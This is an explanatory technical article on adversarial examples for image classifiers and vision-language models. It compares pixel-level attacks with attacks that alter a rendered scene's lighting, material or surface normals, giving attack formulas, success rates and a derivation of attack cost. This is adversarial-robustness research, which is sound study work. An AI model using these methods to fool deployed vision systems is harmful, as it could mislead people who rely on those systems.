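# Why attacks through lighting, material and shape succeed less often than attacks on pixels

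## Two ways to fool an image classifier: changing pixels and changing the scene

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a label such as "panda" or "school bus". An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make the classifier return a wrong label, typically so slightly that a person still sees the same object. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term and showed that these alterations do far more damage than random noise. With noise so heavy that handwritten digits were hardly readable, the classifier still labeled 51% of them correctly, while a tuned change roughly one sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

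An image-space attack changes the pixel values directly, each pixel independently of the others. A physical-parameter attack changes the scene's lighting, the shape and material of its surfaces, or the position of its objects, then uses a graphics program to render the new picture. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) compared the two in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* and found that scene changes fooled the same networks less often and needed larger visible changes to succeed.

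Attacks that change the scene succeed less often than attacks on pixels, but they are not necessarily a smaller threat to people who rely on an image classifier. A lamp could easily shift or an object turn in front of a real camera, while a carefully computed pattern of pixel changes is unlikely to occur there.

### Changing pixels

Most of the experiments assume white-box access. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Few real attackers have white-box access, but researchers usually defend the assumption on the grounds that it tests a system against the worst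 case.

Full knowledge matters because it lets the attacker compute the gradient of the network's loss. The loss $J(x, y)$ is small when the network assigns high probability to the correct label $y$ for the image $x$, and large when it does not. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while the attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ has one entry for every pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

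Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line attack, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Every pixel value changes by the same small amount $\epsilon$, increasing where the gradient is positive and decreasing where it is negative. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, this changed the label GoogLeNet, a large network at the time, gave to a photograph.

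Goodfellow and colleagues argue that tiny pixel changes can fool a classifier because the effects of very many small changes add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. If the score for some label were a weighted sum of those numbers, with each weight either 0.01 or −0.01, moving every number by one brightness level out of 255 in the direction of its weight's sign would raise the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If each number moved by the same amount in a random direction, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.015, nearly four hundred times less. The attack is therefore strong because it chooses the direction of each change separately to match the weight. A real network is not a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it behaves enough like one near a given image for the same reasoning to apply.

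A single big step trusts the gradient too far from where the attacker computed it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small ones, recomputing the gradient each time:

$$x_{n+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_n + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_n, y))\big)$$

Clipping keeps every pixel value within $\epsilon$ of the original. The step size $\alpha$ is one brightness level, and for $\epsilon = 16$ the attack takes 20 steps. At large $\epsilon$, the one-step attack obscures the picture with noise, while the iterated version finds finer changes that leave the picture recognisable and confuse the classifier more often.

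### Changing the scene

A renderer is a program that computes an image from a description of a scene. *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering* (2020) divides the job into two problems: working out what is visible in each pixel, and working out what colour it has. For a matte surface under a single distant lamp, the second problem has a very short answer:

$$B = a \cdot I \cdot \cos\theta$$

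Here $B$ is the brightness of the point and $I$ is the intensity of the light. The albedo $a$, roughly the point's paint color, is the share of red, green and blue light that the point reflects, with a separate value for each color. The angle $\theta$ is the angle between the direction of the lamp and the surface normal, which is the direction the surface faces at that point. A surface receives the most light per unit of area when it faces the lamp squarely, and almost none when the light only grazes it.

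A grey point with albedo 0.8, lit by a lamp of intensity 1 at an angle of 60 degrees (cosine 0.5), has a brightness of 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is level 102 on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. An attacker who needs this pixel at level 107 can change any one of the three factors, but the side effects differ a good deal. Suppose the object fills half of a 448-by-448 image and the lamp reaches all of its visible surface.

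| Change | This pixel | Pixels that change |
|---|---|---|
| Albedo of this point, from 0.80 to 0.84 | 102 → 107 | 1 |
| Normal at this point, tilted 1.7° toward the lamp | 102 → 107 | 1 |
| Lamp intensity, from 1.00 to 1.05 | 102 → 107 | about 100,000, all brighter by 5% |
| Lamp direction, moved 1.7° toward this point's normal | 102 → 107 | about 100,000, some brighter and some darker |

The attack in the albedo row is equivalent to an attack on pixels, because it can repaint each point of a surface separately in each colour. Zeng and colleagues therefore interpret pixel attacks as per-pixel changes of albedo. Tilting a surface normal is nearly as local, though under white light it scales red, green and blue by the same factor. It is local because their renderer stores a separate normal for every pixel. If the scene instead describes the object as a mesh of triangles, moving one corner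 tilts every triangle that meets there and changes all the pixels those triangles cover.

Few real surfaces are perfectly matte. More generally, a material's bidirectional reflectance distribution function (BRDF) gives the amount of light it reflects from each incoming direction to each outgoing one. This function is a constant set by the albedo for a matte surface, but peaks near the mirror direction for a glossy one, which produces highlights. An attacker who changes the material of a whole object changes most of the pixels that show it. Moving the object changes the image even more, because it also changes which surface each pixel shows.

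Putting the renderer in front of the classifier gives a chain. Write $X$ for the scene parameters, $r$ for the renderer and $f$ for the network:

$$X \;\longrightarrow\; r(X) \;\longrightarrow\; f(r(X))$$

The attacker may touch only $X$, but the quantity to push is still the loss at the far end. If the renderer is differentiable, meaning that it also supplies the derivative of each pixel with respect to each scene parameter, the chain rule joins the two halves. For a scene parameter $X_d$ and pixel values $Y_i$,

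$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial X_d} = \sum_i \frac{\partial J}{\partial Y_i}\,\frac{\partial Y_i}{\partial X_d}$$

The first factor in each term is the network's gradient with respect to the image, which a pixel attacker also uses. The second factor comes from the renderer. For lamp intensity and the grey point described above, the second factor is $a\cos\theta = 0.4$, so a small increase in lamp intensity raises that pixel's value by 0.4 times as much. The sum runs over every pixel the lamp lights, and terms of opposite sign cancel. For the albedo of a single point, the sum has only one term.

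With this derivative, the attacker can reuse the old algorithms almost unchanged. *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) converts an attack by perturbing the scene vector instead of the image and using the chain rule wherever the original attack takes a gradient. Zeng and colleagues similarly adapted the iterated sign attack, stepping along the sign of the gradient with respect to normals, lighting and material.

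Not every parameter has a usable derivative. When an object slides sideways, a pixel at its edge can jump from the object's colour to the background's, and *Physically Based Rendering in the Latent Space* (2026) notes that differentiating through such jumps requires care. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) computed exact derivatives for matte surfaces under distant light, but ignored changes of visibility because it treated the perturbations as infinitesimal. The differentiable renderer that Zeng and colleagues used could not move or rotate objects.

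For those changes they turned to Blender, an open-source graphics program that makes better pictures but offered them no derivatives, and estimated each one by finite differences:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial X_d} \approx \frac{J(X + \delta e_d) - J(X - \delta e_d)}{2\delta}$$

The vector $e_d$ picks out one parameter. The attacker raises that parameter by a small $\delta$, renders the scene and runs the network, then lowers it and repeats the process. Their Blender scenes for object classification had 14 adjustable parameters, so a full gradient takes 28 renderings. The same method applied to a separate normal for each pixel of a 448-by-448 image, with two angles per normal, would take about 800,000. Finite differences therefore suit attacks with few parameters, most of which affect many pixels at once. *UNDREAM* (2025) says researchers still have to choose between photorealistic simulators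 without gradients, such as Unreal Engine, and differentiable renderers with restricted scenes, and it offers a way to connect the two.

### What a success rate measures

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines an attack's success rate as the share of images that the classifier gets wrong after the attack, counting only images it got right before. Without this restriction, the classifier's ordinary mistakes would count as successes for the attack.

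The budget is the largest change the attack may make. In image space it is usually the $\epsilon$ of the formulas above, which caps the change to any single pixel value. Without a cap the success rate is uninformative, because an attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a bus, and the label "bus" would then be correct. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) insists that an evaluation constrain the attacker, because a large enough perturbation alters what the image means.

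The success rate of pixel attacks can vary widely even among small budgets. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, to make it report the content of a different picture. They counted a success only if the model named the new object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the old one was. With pixel changes capped at 2 levels out of 255, the attack succeeded 8.7% of the time. The rate rose to 38.2% at 4 levels, 64.4% at 8 and 72% at 16. Under a looser criterion that required the model only to confirm the new object, the rate at 2 levels was 35%.

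Testing at only one perturbation budget can also mislead about which classifier is stronger. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) plotted the accuracy of defended classifiers against the size of the perturbation and found that the ranking changes with that size. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 17 defences moved at least five places under one common measure of size when the budget changed from its usual value. They also warn that a low success rate may mean either that the classifier is robust or that the attack searched badly, and the same ambiguity applies to scene attacks when only the success rate is known.

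Comparing attacks on pixels with attacks on scenes raises a further difficulty, which is the choice of units. How many degrees of rotation equal a lamp 5% brighter? Jain and colleagues doubt that any single function captures distance across such different parameters. Liu and colleagues set the budget on the scene parameters anyway, arguing that pixel differences are a poor guide to what happens in the world. Zeng and colleagues went the other way and measured everything on the finished image. They capped the change to pixel values in their differentiable experiments, and they reported the perceptibility of each successful attack, the root-mean-square change in the colours of the rendered image:

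$$p = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \Delta y_i \rVert^2}$$

$N$ is the number of pixels, and $\Delta y_i$ is the change in the red, green and blue values of pixel $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlike a budget, which limits the attack in advance, $p$ measures how much the attack actually changed the image.

Changing every colour value in an image by one level out of 255 gives $p = \sqrt{3}/255$, about 0.007. Changing 1% of the pixels by ten levels gives the same figure, though a viewer might well notice only one of these changes. If the whole object in the worked example shares the brightness of its grey point, the 5% brighter lamp gives about 0.024, more than three times as much, though most people would attribute the difference to the weather. So $p$ puts the two kinds of attack on the same scale, but it gives large values to broad changes of light that a viewer would readily accept.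 Comparing attacks by $p$ is a fair test of whether scene changes can be hidden as well as pixel changes can, but it is less clearly a test of whether they look natural.

### Simulated attacks and real ones

The word "physical" has two meanings in this literature. A physical-parameter attack changes quantities that have a physical meaning, but it can take place entirely inside a computer, as it did in the experiments of Zeng and colleagues, who list testing in real-world scenes as future work. A real-world attack puts an actual object or light in front of a camera. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks "physically realizable" in their taxonomy, and cite an early case in which a printed pair of spectacle frames misled face recognition.

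Whether an attack is carried out in the real world is separate from whether it changes pixels or the scene. Kurakin and colleagues computed perturbations pixel by pixel, with no scene in mind, then printed the adversarial images on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone. A large fraction of those images still fooled the classifier. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed the same procedure, but printing destroyed the purely digital perturbations. The attack worked only once its computation took the printing and photographing into account.

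Attacks that use real light often start in simulation. *VIPA* (2026), a projector attack, first fits a differentiable model of the projector, the scene and the camera, then uses that model to search for the image to project.

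## The direct comparison: Zeng and colleagues' experiments

Zeng and colleagues worked in simulators, so they could attack the same picture both through its pixels and through the scene it was rendered from. They first posted the study in 2017 and presented the final version in 2019 at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. The networks they attacked are now very old, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on a current model, so the reliability of their numbers still matters.

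### The set-up

The objects came from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models sorted into 55 classes such as cap, bench and table. Zeng and colleagues attacked two networks, the 8-layer AlexNet and the 34-layer ResNet-34. Both had been trained to classify photographs, so Zeng and colleagues trained them further on rendered images, which look quite different. The resulting classifiers were only moderately accurate. In the first version of the experiment, with 51 classes, AlexNet labeled 73.59% of the test renderings correctly and ResNet-34 labeled 79.35% correctly. The attacks in the final version started from 233 test images that the networks classified correctly with high confidence.

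Each attack used the iterated sign method, which lowered the probability of the correct class a little with every rendering. The attack stopped when another class became more probable than the correct one, or after 120 rounds.

Zeng and colleagues attacked the parameters for surface normals, illumination and material, first one set at a time and then all together. The illumination was an environment map, a panoramic picture that stores how much light arrives from each direction.

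The experimenters also limited each pixel's change from the original image to 18 levels out of 255, and the program trimmed any larger change after each rendering. A trimmed image no longer matches exactly what the scene would produce, so they kept the steps small to make trimming rare, and accepted that the attack would need more rounds. The set of images is small because rendering is slow. An attack on all the physical parameters together took about 12 minutes per image on one graphics card.

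### Results with exact derivatives

The final results, as Zeng and colleagues presented them at the conference, are these. The perceptibility $p$ is in thousandths.

| What the attack changed | AlexNet: success | AlexNet: $p$ | ResNet-34: success | ResNet-34: $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 5.7 | 99.57% | 5.1 |
| Surface normals | 89.27% | 10.8 | 88.41% | 9.3 |
| Illumination | 29.61% | 25.8 | 14.16% | 29.3 |
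| Material | 18.88% | 25.8 | 3.43% | 55.2 |
| Normals, illumination and material | 94.42% | 18.1 | 94.85% | 16.4 |

The percentages are out of 233 images, and where success rates are low, the counts are more informative. Changing the light fooled AlexNet on 69 images and ResNet-34 on 33. Changing the material fooled ResNet-34 on only 8, so the figure of 55.2 is an average over those 8 images and is weak evidence.

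Changing every colour value by one brightness level gives a $p$ of about 6.8 in these units. The pixel attack on AlexNet therefore changed the image by the equivalent of less than one level in every colour value, the attack on normals by about 1.6 levels, and the attack on light by 3.8.

The real gap in $p$ is probably wider than that, because the averages cover only successful attacks. For the light attack on AlexNet, the average covers the 69 images that were easiest to attack. The other 164 would presumably have needed larger changes, if any change of light would have worked at all. The pixel attack succeeded on every image, so its average includes the hard ones too.

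Attacking all three sets of parameters together fooled AlexNet on 220 images, 12 more than attacking the normals alone, but at a clearly higher $p$. This is probably in part because the joint attack changes the light and the material at every step, even where they contribute little, and those changes alter many pixels. The 12 additional images may also be harder to attack.

ResNet-34 was the better classifier, and it withstood changes of light and material much better than AlexNet did, but it was no better against changes to pixels and surface normals. With only two networks, this is just a hint. A plausible explanation is that training teaches a network to ignore the broad changes of light in its data but does little against finely tuned patterns that don't appear there.

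The first version of the study gives some idea of how stable these figures are. In it, Zeng and colleagues attacked 255 images, and the success rates on AlexNet were 100% for pixels, 89.02% for normals, 37.65% for light and 21.57% for material. The order was the same on ResNet-34. The perceptibility values changed far more between the versions than the success rates did. For the light attack on AlexNet, $p$ was 43.9 in the first version and 25.8 in the second. I would therefore rely on the ranking rather than the exact size of the visible changes.

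### Blender scenes and question answering

It would be unusual for an attacker to control a separate surface normal for every pixel. The Blender experiments instead used quantities that a person could adjust by hand: the object's colour, rotation and position, and the strength and direction of the light. Blender does not supply derivatives, so Zeng and colleagues estimated them using a method borrowed from ZOO, an existing attack for networks whose gradients are hidden. At each step, ZOO samples some of the parameters and changes only those.

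With these controls the scene attack did badly. In classification it succeeded only about 10% of the time, by Zeng and colleagues' own summary.

The few successful attacks are interesting mainly because they are easy to describe. In Zeng and colleagues' featured example, the network classified a cap as a helmet with a probability of 49.6%. The attack had turned the cap by about half a degree at most around any axis, shifted it by two thousandths of a unit, changed its red, green and blue values by 0.09, 0.05 and −0.05, and slightly altered the lamp. Caps and helmets are similar classes, but the success rate counts this mistake the same as mistaking a cap for a bench.

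The second task was visual question answering, in which a network answers a written question about a picture. The pictures came from CLEVR, a generator of simple scenes with several coloured solids. The network, called IEP, translates the question into a short program, assembles a small neural network for each step of the program, and picks one of 32 answers. Zeng and colleagues used 100 images, each with three questions that the network had answered correctly.

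With the differentiable renderer, the pixel attack changed 96.33% of the answers ($p = 2.1 \times 10^{-3}$). Attacks on normals changed 83.67% ($p = 6.8 \times 10^{-3}$), on illumination 48.67%, or 146 of 300 ($p = 9.5 \times 10^{-3}$), on material 8.33% ($p = 12.3 \times 10^{-3}$), and on all three together 90.67% ($p = 8.8 \times 10^{-3}$). The order is the same as for classification, but the illumination attack succeeded much more often here, perhaps because many CLEVR questions ask for a count or a comparison, so misreading one small object is enough to make the answer wrong.

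Zeng and colleagues reported in their conference talk that, with Blender, the scene attack on question answering succeeded about 20% of the time. In both tasks, pixel attacks on the Blender scenes succeeded far more easily and needed much smaller changes to the picture. The scene attack may have succeeded less often partly because it used estimated derivatives.

### Why normals did better than light and material

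The differentiable renderer came from Liu, Ceylan and colleagues (2017), in *Material Editing Using a Physically Based Rendering Network*. The title can mislead. Their system does contain networks that learn to guess an object's normals, light and material from a picture, but the renderer itself has learned nothing. It is a fixed formula for the brightness of pixel $p$:

$$I_p = \sum_{\omega} f(\omega, \omega_o, m)\; L(\omega)\; \max(0,\, n_p \cdot \omega)\; d\omega$$

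The sum runs over the directions $\omega$ from which light arrives. $L(\omega)$ is the light from that direction, $n_p$ is the normal at the pixel, and $f$ is the BRDF of the material $m$, with the camera in direction $\omega_o$. $d\omega$ is the small patch of sky that each direction represents. Because the formula is fixed, the mistakes that the attack causes must come from the classifier, not from the quirks of a learned image generator.

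The formula for a pixel uses only that pixel's own normal, while $L$ and $m$ are the same for every pixel of the object. Zeng and colleagues explain the ranking by this difference. An attack on normals can adjust the image point by point, almost as a pixel attack does, while a change of light or material also alters pixels where the change works against the attacker.

The locality is exact in this renderer partly because the formula omits light bouncing between surfaces and shadows cast by one part of an object on another. A dent in a real object could shade the area around it.

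The number of adjustable values falls in roughly the same order as the success rates. A picture of 448 by 448 pixels has 602,112 colour values and 401,408 normal angles. The renderer, as Liu, Ceylan and colleagues describe it, has 8,192 directions in its environment map and 108 material parameters. But the number of values probably doesn't fully explain the success rates, because the light attack on AlexNet had about 76 times as many values to adjust as the material attack and succeeded only about 1.6 times as often.

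There are two possible explanations for the lower success rate. Very few of the allowed changes of light may produce a picture that the network gets wrong, in which case a better search would not help much. Or there may be plenty of such changes that the search misses, because a step that helps at one pixel hurts at another. Zeng and colleagues lean toward the second explanation in their supplement, where they say that the coupling of pixels makes optimization harder and that a more powerful optimizer might find more adversarial examples. They also report that the attack still failed on some objects when it ran for more rounds, especially under changes of light and material. This could support the first explanation, but the extra rounds used the same simple method, so they do not show which explanation is right.

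### Was a shared pixel limit fair?

A limit on the finished image avoids the problem of units, and it treats all the attacks alike in that none may change any pixel by more than 18 levels.

In practice the limit is much tighter for light than for pixels. If a lamp dims by 10%, a matte point at level 240 drops to 216, and the program trims that 24-level change. When an object has a point that bright, the lamp can dim by at most 7.5% before the program trims the change. A passing cloud dims outdoor light by far more than that. The pixel attack needed a change of less than one level on average, well within the limit.

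Trimming can also make an attack fail, because it removes part of the change that the altered scene would have produced. Zeng and colleagues reduced that risk by taking small steps, but they note that steps that are too small never add up to enough to change the label. The limit could therefore hinder an attack even when the program trimmed nothing.

In the question-answering experiments, attacks that changed the material did not succeed more easily on questions about whether an object was metal or rubber than on other questions. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the limit on the attacks, which allowed the material to change only slightly. The low figures for light and material therefore come from attacks that had to stay nearly invisible, and are weak evidence about attacks that only have to look natural.

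### Confident images and a simple search

Choosing the images that the network was surest about makes every attack harder, because it removes borderline cases, where almost any disturbance would change the label. The pixel attack still succeeded on practically all of the chosen images, so the extra difficulty could noticeably lower only the physical attacks' success rates. The gap in success rates would probably be smaller on ordinary images, where the network is less sure.

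The search was basic. Xiaohui Zeng, the study's first author, called it "not really fancy" in an interview at the conference. In the first version, Zeng and colleagues did tune it somewhat, trying six step sizes between 0.0008 and 0.01 for each set of parameters and keeping the best.

The sign method moves every parameter in a set by the same amount. That is reasonable for pixels, which all share one scale, and for normals, which are all angles. But Liu, Ceylan and colleagues note that the 108 material parameters have different scales, and they rescaled the parameters before training their networks to predict them. Unless an attack does something similar, a step that hardly affects one parameter may be far too large for another. Some of the weakness of the material attack could come from this mismatch rather than from how well the attacked network handles materials.

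### Normals that may belong to no surface

The attack on surface normals is the strongest of the physical attacks, but it may also be the least physical. This is an inference from how the renderer stores shape, not an experimental finding.

The normals of a real surface depend on one another because they all derive from a single height at each point. Suppose the normals at four neighbouring pixels in a square imply that the surface rises by 0.02 along the bottom edge, stays level up the right side, falls by 0.05 on the way back along the top, and stays level down the left side. A full circuit would then end at the starting point but 0.03 lower, so no continuous surface has those normals.

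For a smooth surface with height $z(x, y)$, seen from straight above, the rule is that

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial y}\left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right) = \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial y}\right)$$

A surface's two slopes determine its normal, which points along $(-\partial z/\partial x,\, -\partial z/\partial y,\, 1)$. A field of normals that obeys this rule is called integrable, meaning that some surface fits it. A surface has one free number per pixel, its height, but the attack had two, the angles of the normal. It moved each angle up or down according to the network's gradient, and nothing in the method kept neighbouring normals consistent, so the result was probably not integrable.

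One way around this, though a strained one, is to build the surface from tiny separate facets with small steps between them, like a Fresnel lens, so that each facet can have almost any tilt. Someone could in principle mill such an object, but the steps would be visible from other angles and would cast shadows that the renderer leaves out.

The tilts were probably slight. In the earlier worked example, a tilt of about half a degree changes the grey point by 1.6 levels. A true surface may lie close enough to the attacked normals to fool the network too. One could check by fitting the nearest such surface, rendering it, and seeing whether the network still mislabels it. Another option is to attack a mesh instead. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks that use differentiable rendering, describes how *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* carries the gradient through the normals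 to the corners of the mesh, so that the normals always belong to some surface.

Until someone makes that check, the combined attack's 94% is weak evidence about real objects, since the normals alone account for most of it. Only the light, material and Blender results depend on recognisably physical changes, and none of them reached 30% in classification.

### Comparisons on newer models

Research since then has gone in other directions. Of the 28 works that Hull and colleagues reviewed, 15 attacked textures and only two attacked illumination: the study by Zeng and colleagues and *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that tests attacks on current object detectors under different weather, light and camera paths. The system again optimizes an object's texture, and there is no matching attack on pixels.

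Two studies attack newer models with light. Both target versions of CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, and use the same 300 photographs. In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) used a learned relighting model to place three soft lights in each scene, and searched for the most damaging arrangement. Accuracy fell from 97% to 46% for the smallest model, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, and from 98% to 84% for the largest, EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14. Random lights, with no search, lowered the smallest model's accuracy to 71%, so about half of its loss came from relighting alone.

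A year later, Zhao, Hu and colleagues brought the largest model down to 36% by adding a single coloured triangle of light with nine adjustable parameters (*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, 2026). The earlier attack's low success rate therefore did not mean that the model was safe from other lighting attacks. The two attacks do differ in kind, since the triangle has sharp edges and a definite place in the picture, and neither study had a pixel limit like the one in the 2019 experiments. Neither study includes a pixel attack, so we can't tell from them whether the old gap persists.

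The closest thing to a modern parallel is an experiment in *Light as Deception* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It attacked BLIP-2, a model that writes captions, by relighting photographs with the same relighting model. A reference picture, which represents the light as a smooth blend of two colours, controls the relighting. The attack could adjust the few settings that generate this blend or change the reference picture freely, pixel by pixel. The damage was measured with CIDEr, which scores how well a caption agrees with captions written by people.

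The score was 1.330 on the original photographs. Adjusting the settings lowered it to 1.136, changing the reference picture lowered it to 0.868, and doing both lowered it to 0.811. As in the older experiments, changing a few global settings was much less effective than changing every point independently. The attack on the reference picture has the same weakness as the attack on normals, because a picture altered pixel by pixel need not correspond to any arrangement of real lamps.

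## Why rendering limits the image changes an attacker can reach

Zeng and colleagues attribute the weakness of their scene attacks to the way a renderer couples pixels. For small changes, a short calculation gives how much this coupling should weaken an attack.

### The cost of a small change

Let the margin $m$ be the network's score for the correct label minus its score for the highest-scoring other label. The label changes when the margin reaches zero. Let $g$ be the gradient whose entries give the rate at which raising each pixel value reduces the margin. If a pixel's entry is 3, raising that pixel by 0.01 reduces the margin by 0.03. A small image change $\Delta Y$ then reduces the margin by $g \cdot \Delta Y$, the sum over all pixels of each pixel's change times its gradient entry.

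An image-space attacker can choose any $\Delta Y$. We measure the size of a change by $\lVert \Delta Y \rVert$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The change that reduces the margin most for its size is proportional to $g$, and the smallest change that reduces the margin to zero has size $m / \lVert g \rVert$.

A physical-parameter attacker picks a scene change $\Delta X$, and the renderer turns it into

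$$\Delta Y \approx R\,\Delta X$$

The renderer's Jacobian $R$ is the table of derivatives of every pixel value with respect to every scene parameter. Each column of $R$ is a picture that shows how the image responds to one parameter. The reachable image changes are the weighted sums of these pictures. They form a subspace of the space of all image changes, and its dimension $k$ is at most the number of scene parameters. The full space has one dimension for each colour value of each pixel, so its dimension $d$ is $602{,}112$ for a 448-by-448 image.

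The gradient splits into a part $Pg$ that lies inside the subspace, called its projection, and a part at right angles to it. The second part adds nothing to $g \cdot \Delta Y$ for any reachable change. The attacker therefore works with $Pg$ alone and needs a change of size $m / \lVert Pg \rVert$. Dividing by the image-space attacker's figure gives

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\lVert Pg \rVert} = \frac{1}{a}, \qquad a = \frac{\lVert Pg \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

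The alignment $a$ runs from 0 to 1. The formula does not contain the margin, so the factor is the same whether the network's confidence is high or low. Perceptibility $p$ is proportional to $\lVert \Delta Y \rVert$, so the $p$ values of the two attacks should differ by the same factor. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) derives this formula for linear classifiers, where it is exact.

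### An example with four pixels

Suppose an image has four grey pixels with values from 0 to 1, a gradient $g = (3, -3, 2, -2)$ and a margin of 0.26. The gradient's length is $\sqrt{26}$, about 5.1. The smallest pixel change that closes the margin is $(0.03, -0.03, 0.02, -0.02)$, which has a length of about 0.051. It reduces the margin by $0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.26$.

Brightening all four pixels equally has no effect to first order, because $3 - 3 + 2 - 2 = 0$. A lamp on the left might change the pixels in the proportions $(0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1)$. Per unit of brightness, the attacker gains $2.7 + 1.6$ from the first and third pixels and loses $0.6 + 0.2$ because the lamp also brightens the other two, which need to be darker. The net gain is 3.5. Dividing by the length of the lamp's pattern, about 1.22, gives $\lVert Pg \rVert = 2.86$, which is 56% of the length of the gradient. The attacker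 therefore needs about 1.8 times as large a change to the image as a direct pixel attack would need for the same first-order gain.

If we add a lamp on the right with the pattern $(0.1, 0.8, 0.2, 0.9)$, dimming it alone works exactly as well for the attacker as turning up the left lamp alone. Doing both by the same amount gives the pattern $(0.8, -0.6, 0.6, -0.8)$, which is nearly proportional to the gradient.

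| What the attacker controls | Share of the gradient kept | Size of change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel | 100% | 0.051 |
| Overall brightness | 0% | No small change works |
| Left lamp | 56% | 0.091 |
| Both lamps | 97% | 0.053 |

The larger pixel changes that rendering requires can make an attack fail when there is a limit on the change to any one pixel, like the 18 levels out of 255 in the experiments of Zeng and colleagues. Under such a limit, the image-space attacker does best by changing every pixel by 6.6 levels. The left lamp has to raise the first pixel by 17 levels, which is just allowed. If the margin were 0.30 instead of 0.26, the lamp would need almost 20 levels and would fail, while the image-space attacker would need fewer than 8.

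### What a random restriction costs

Without any knowledge of the renderer, one can still ask what happens if the reachable changes form a random subspace. The squared entries of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so each of the $d$ entries contributes $1/d$ on average. Keeping $k$ random dimensions keeps about $k/d$ of the squared length. The alignment is then about $\sqrt{k/d}$, and the cost is

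$$\text{cost} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}$$

Fawzi and colleagues prove that this holds with high probability, up to factors that are close to 1 when $k$ is at least about 250 and further from 1 when $k$ is smaller. Because of the square root, an attacker who loses 99% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as large.

They also tested the formula on four image classifiers, using 1,000 images for each and a new random subspace for every image. For subspaces down to a hundredth of the full dimension, the average change needed to fool the classifier was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted size. The variation between images was larger, up to about a third for the smallest network. In another test, they allowed only changes made by combining the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in random places and sizes, which left one dimension in 228. The network classified the altered picture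 as a pineapple, though a viewer could not tell it from the original.

The extension to neural networks depends on the curvature of the decision boundary, which is the set of images where two labels tie. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side. The boundary must be flatter as $k/d$ shrinks, because an attacker confined to a few dimensions moves a long way almost parallel to it, and even a slight bend adds up over that distance. For 27 dimensions out of 602,112, the theorem requires a ball whose radius is about 300,000 times the distance from the image to the boundary. Sections through the boundaries of real classifiers looked flat enough for a thousandth of the dimensions, but 27 is about twenty times fewer than that. The formula is therefore not guaranteed to hold for a handful of lighting parameters.

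How does the cost show up in success rates? Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, ran iterated gradient attacks inside random subspaces on three networks, the largest being a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Success depended on the budget $\epsilon$ and the dimension through a single quantity:

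$$\epsilon \left(\frac{k}{d}\right)^{1/q}$$

The exponent depends on how the budget measures an image change. For the root-sum-of-squares measure, $q$ is 2, which gives the square root again. For a cap on the largest change to any pixel, $q$ is 1, so halving the number of pixels the attacker may alter has the same effect as halving the budget. The second case describes an attacker who can alter only some pixels. A lamp affects the whole object, so the square root is probably the better guide to how much limiting the attacker to a lamp weakens the attack.

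The success rate fell markedly only when the attacker was limited to less than about 10% of the dimensions. This threshold is unsurprising if ordinary budgets are several times larger than an attack on pixels needs, as they often are, because the attacker can then lose most of the dimensions before the budget becomes too small. Godfrey and colleagues counted every wrong answer after the attack as a success, including images the network had already got wrong, so their curves do not start at zero.

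### Alignment matters more than the number of dimensions

The two lamps in the four-pixel example span two dimensions out of four. A random pair would have cost a factor of about 1.4, but these two cost only 1.03. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, give a general account of such cases for classifiers with two labels. Their main result is a lower bound on the share of images an attacker can fool from within a given subspace. Apart from constants and some allowance for badly behaved images, it is the share of images for which

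$$\frac{m}{\lVert g \rVert} \le a\,\epsilon$$

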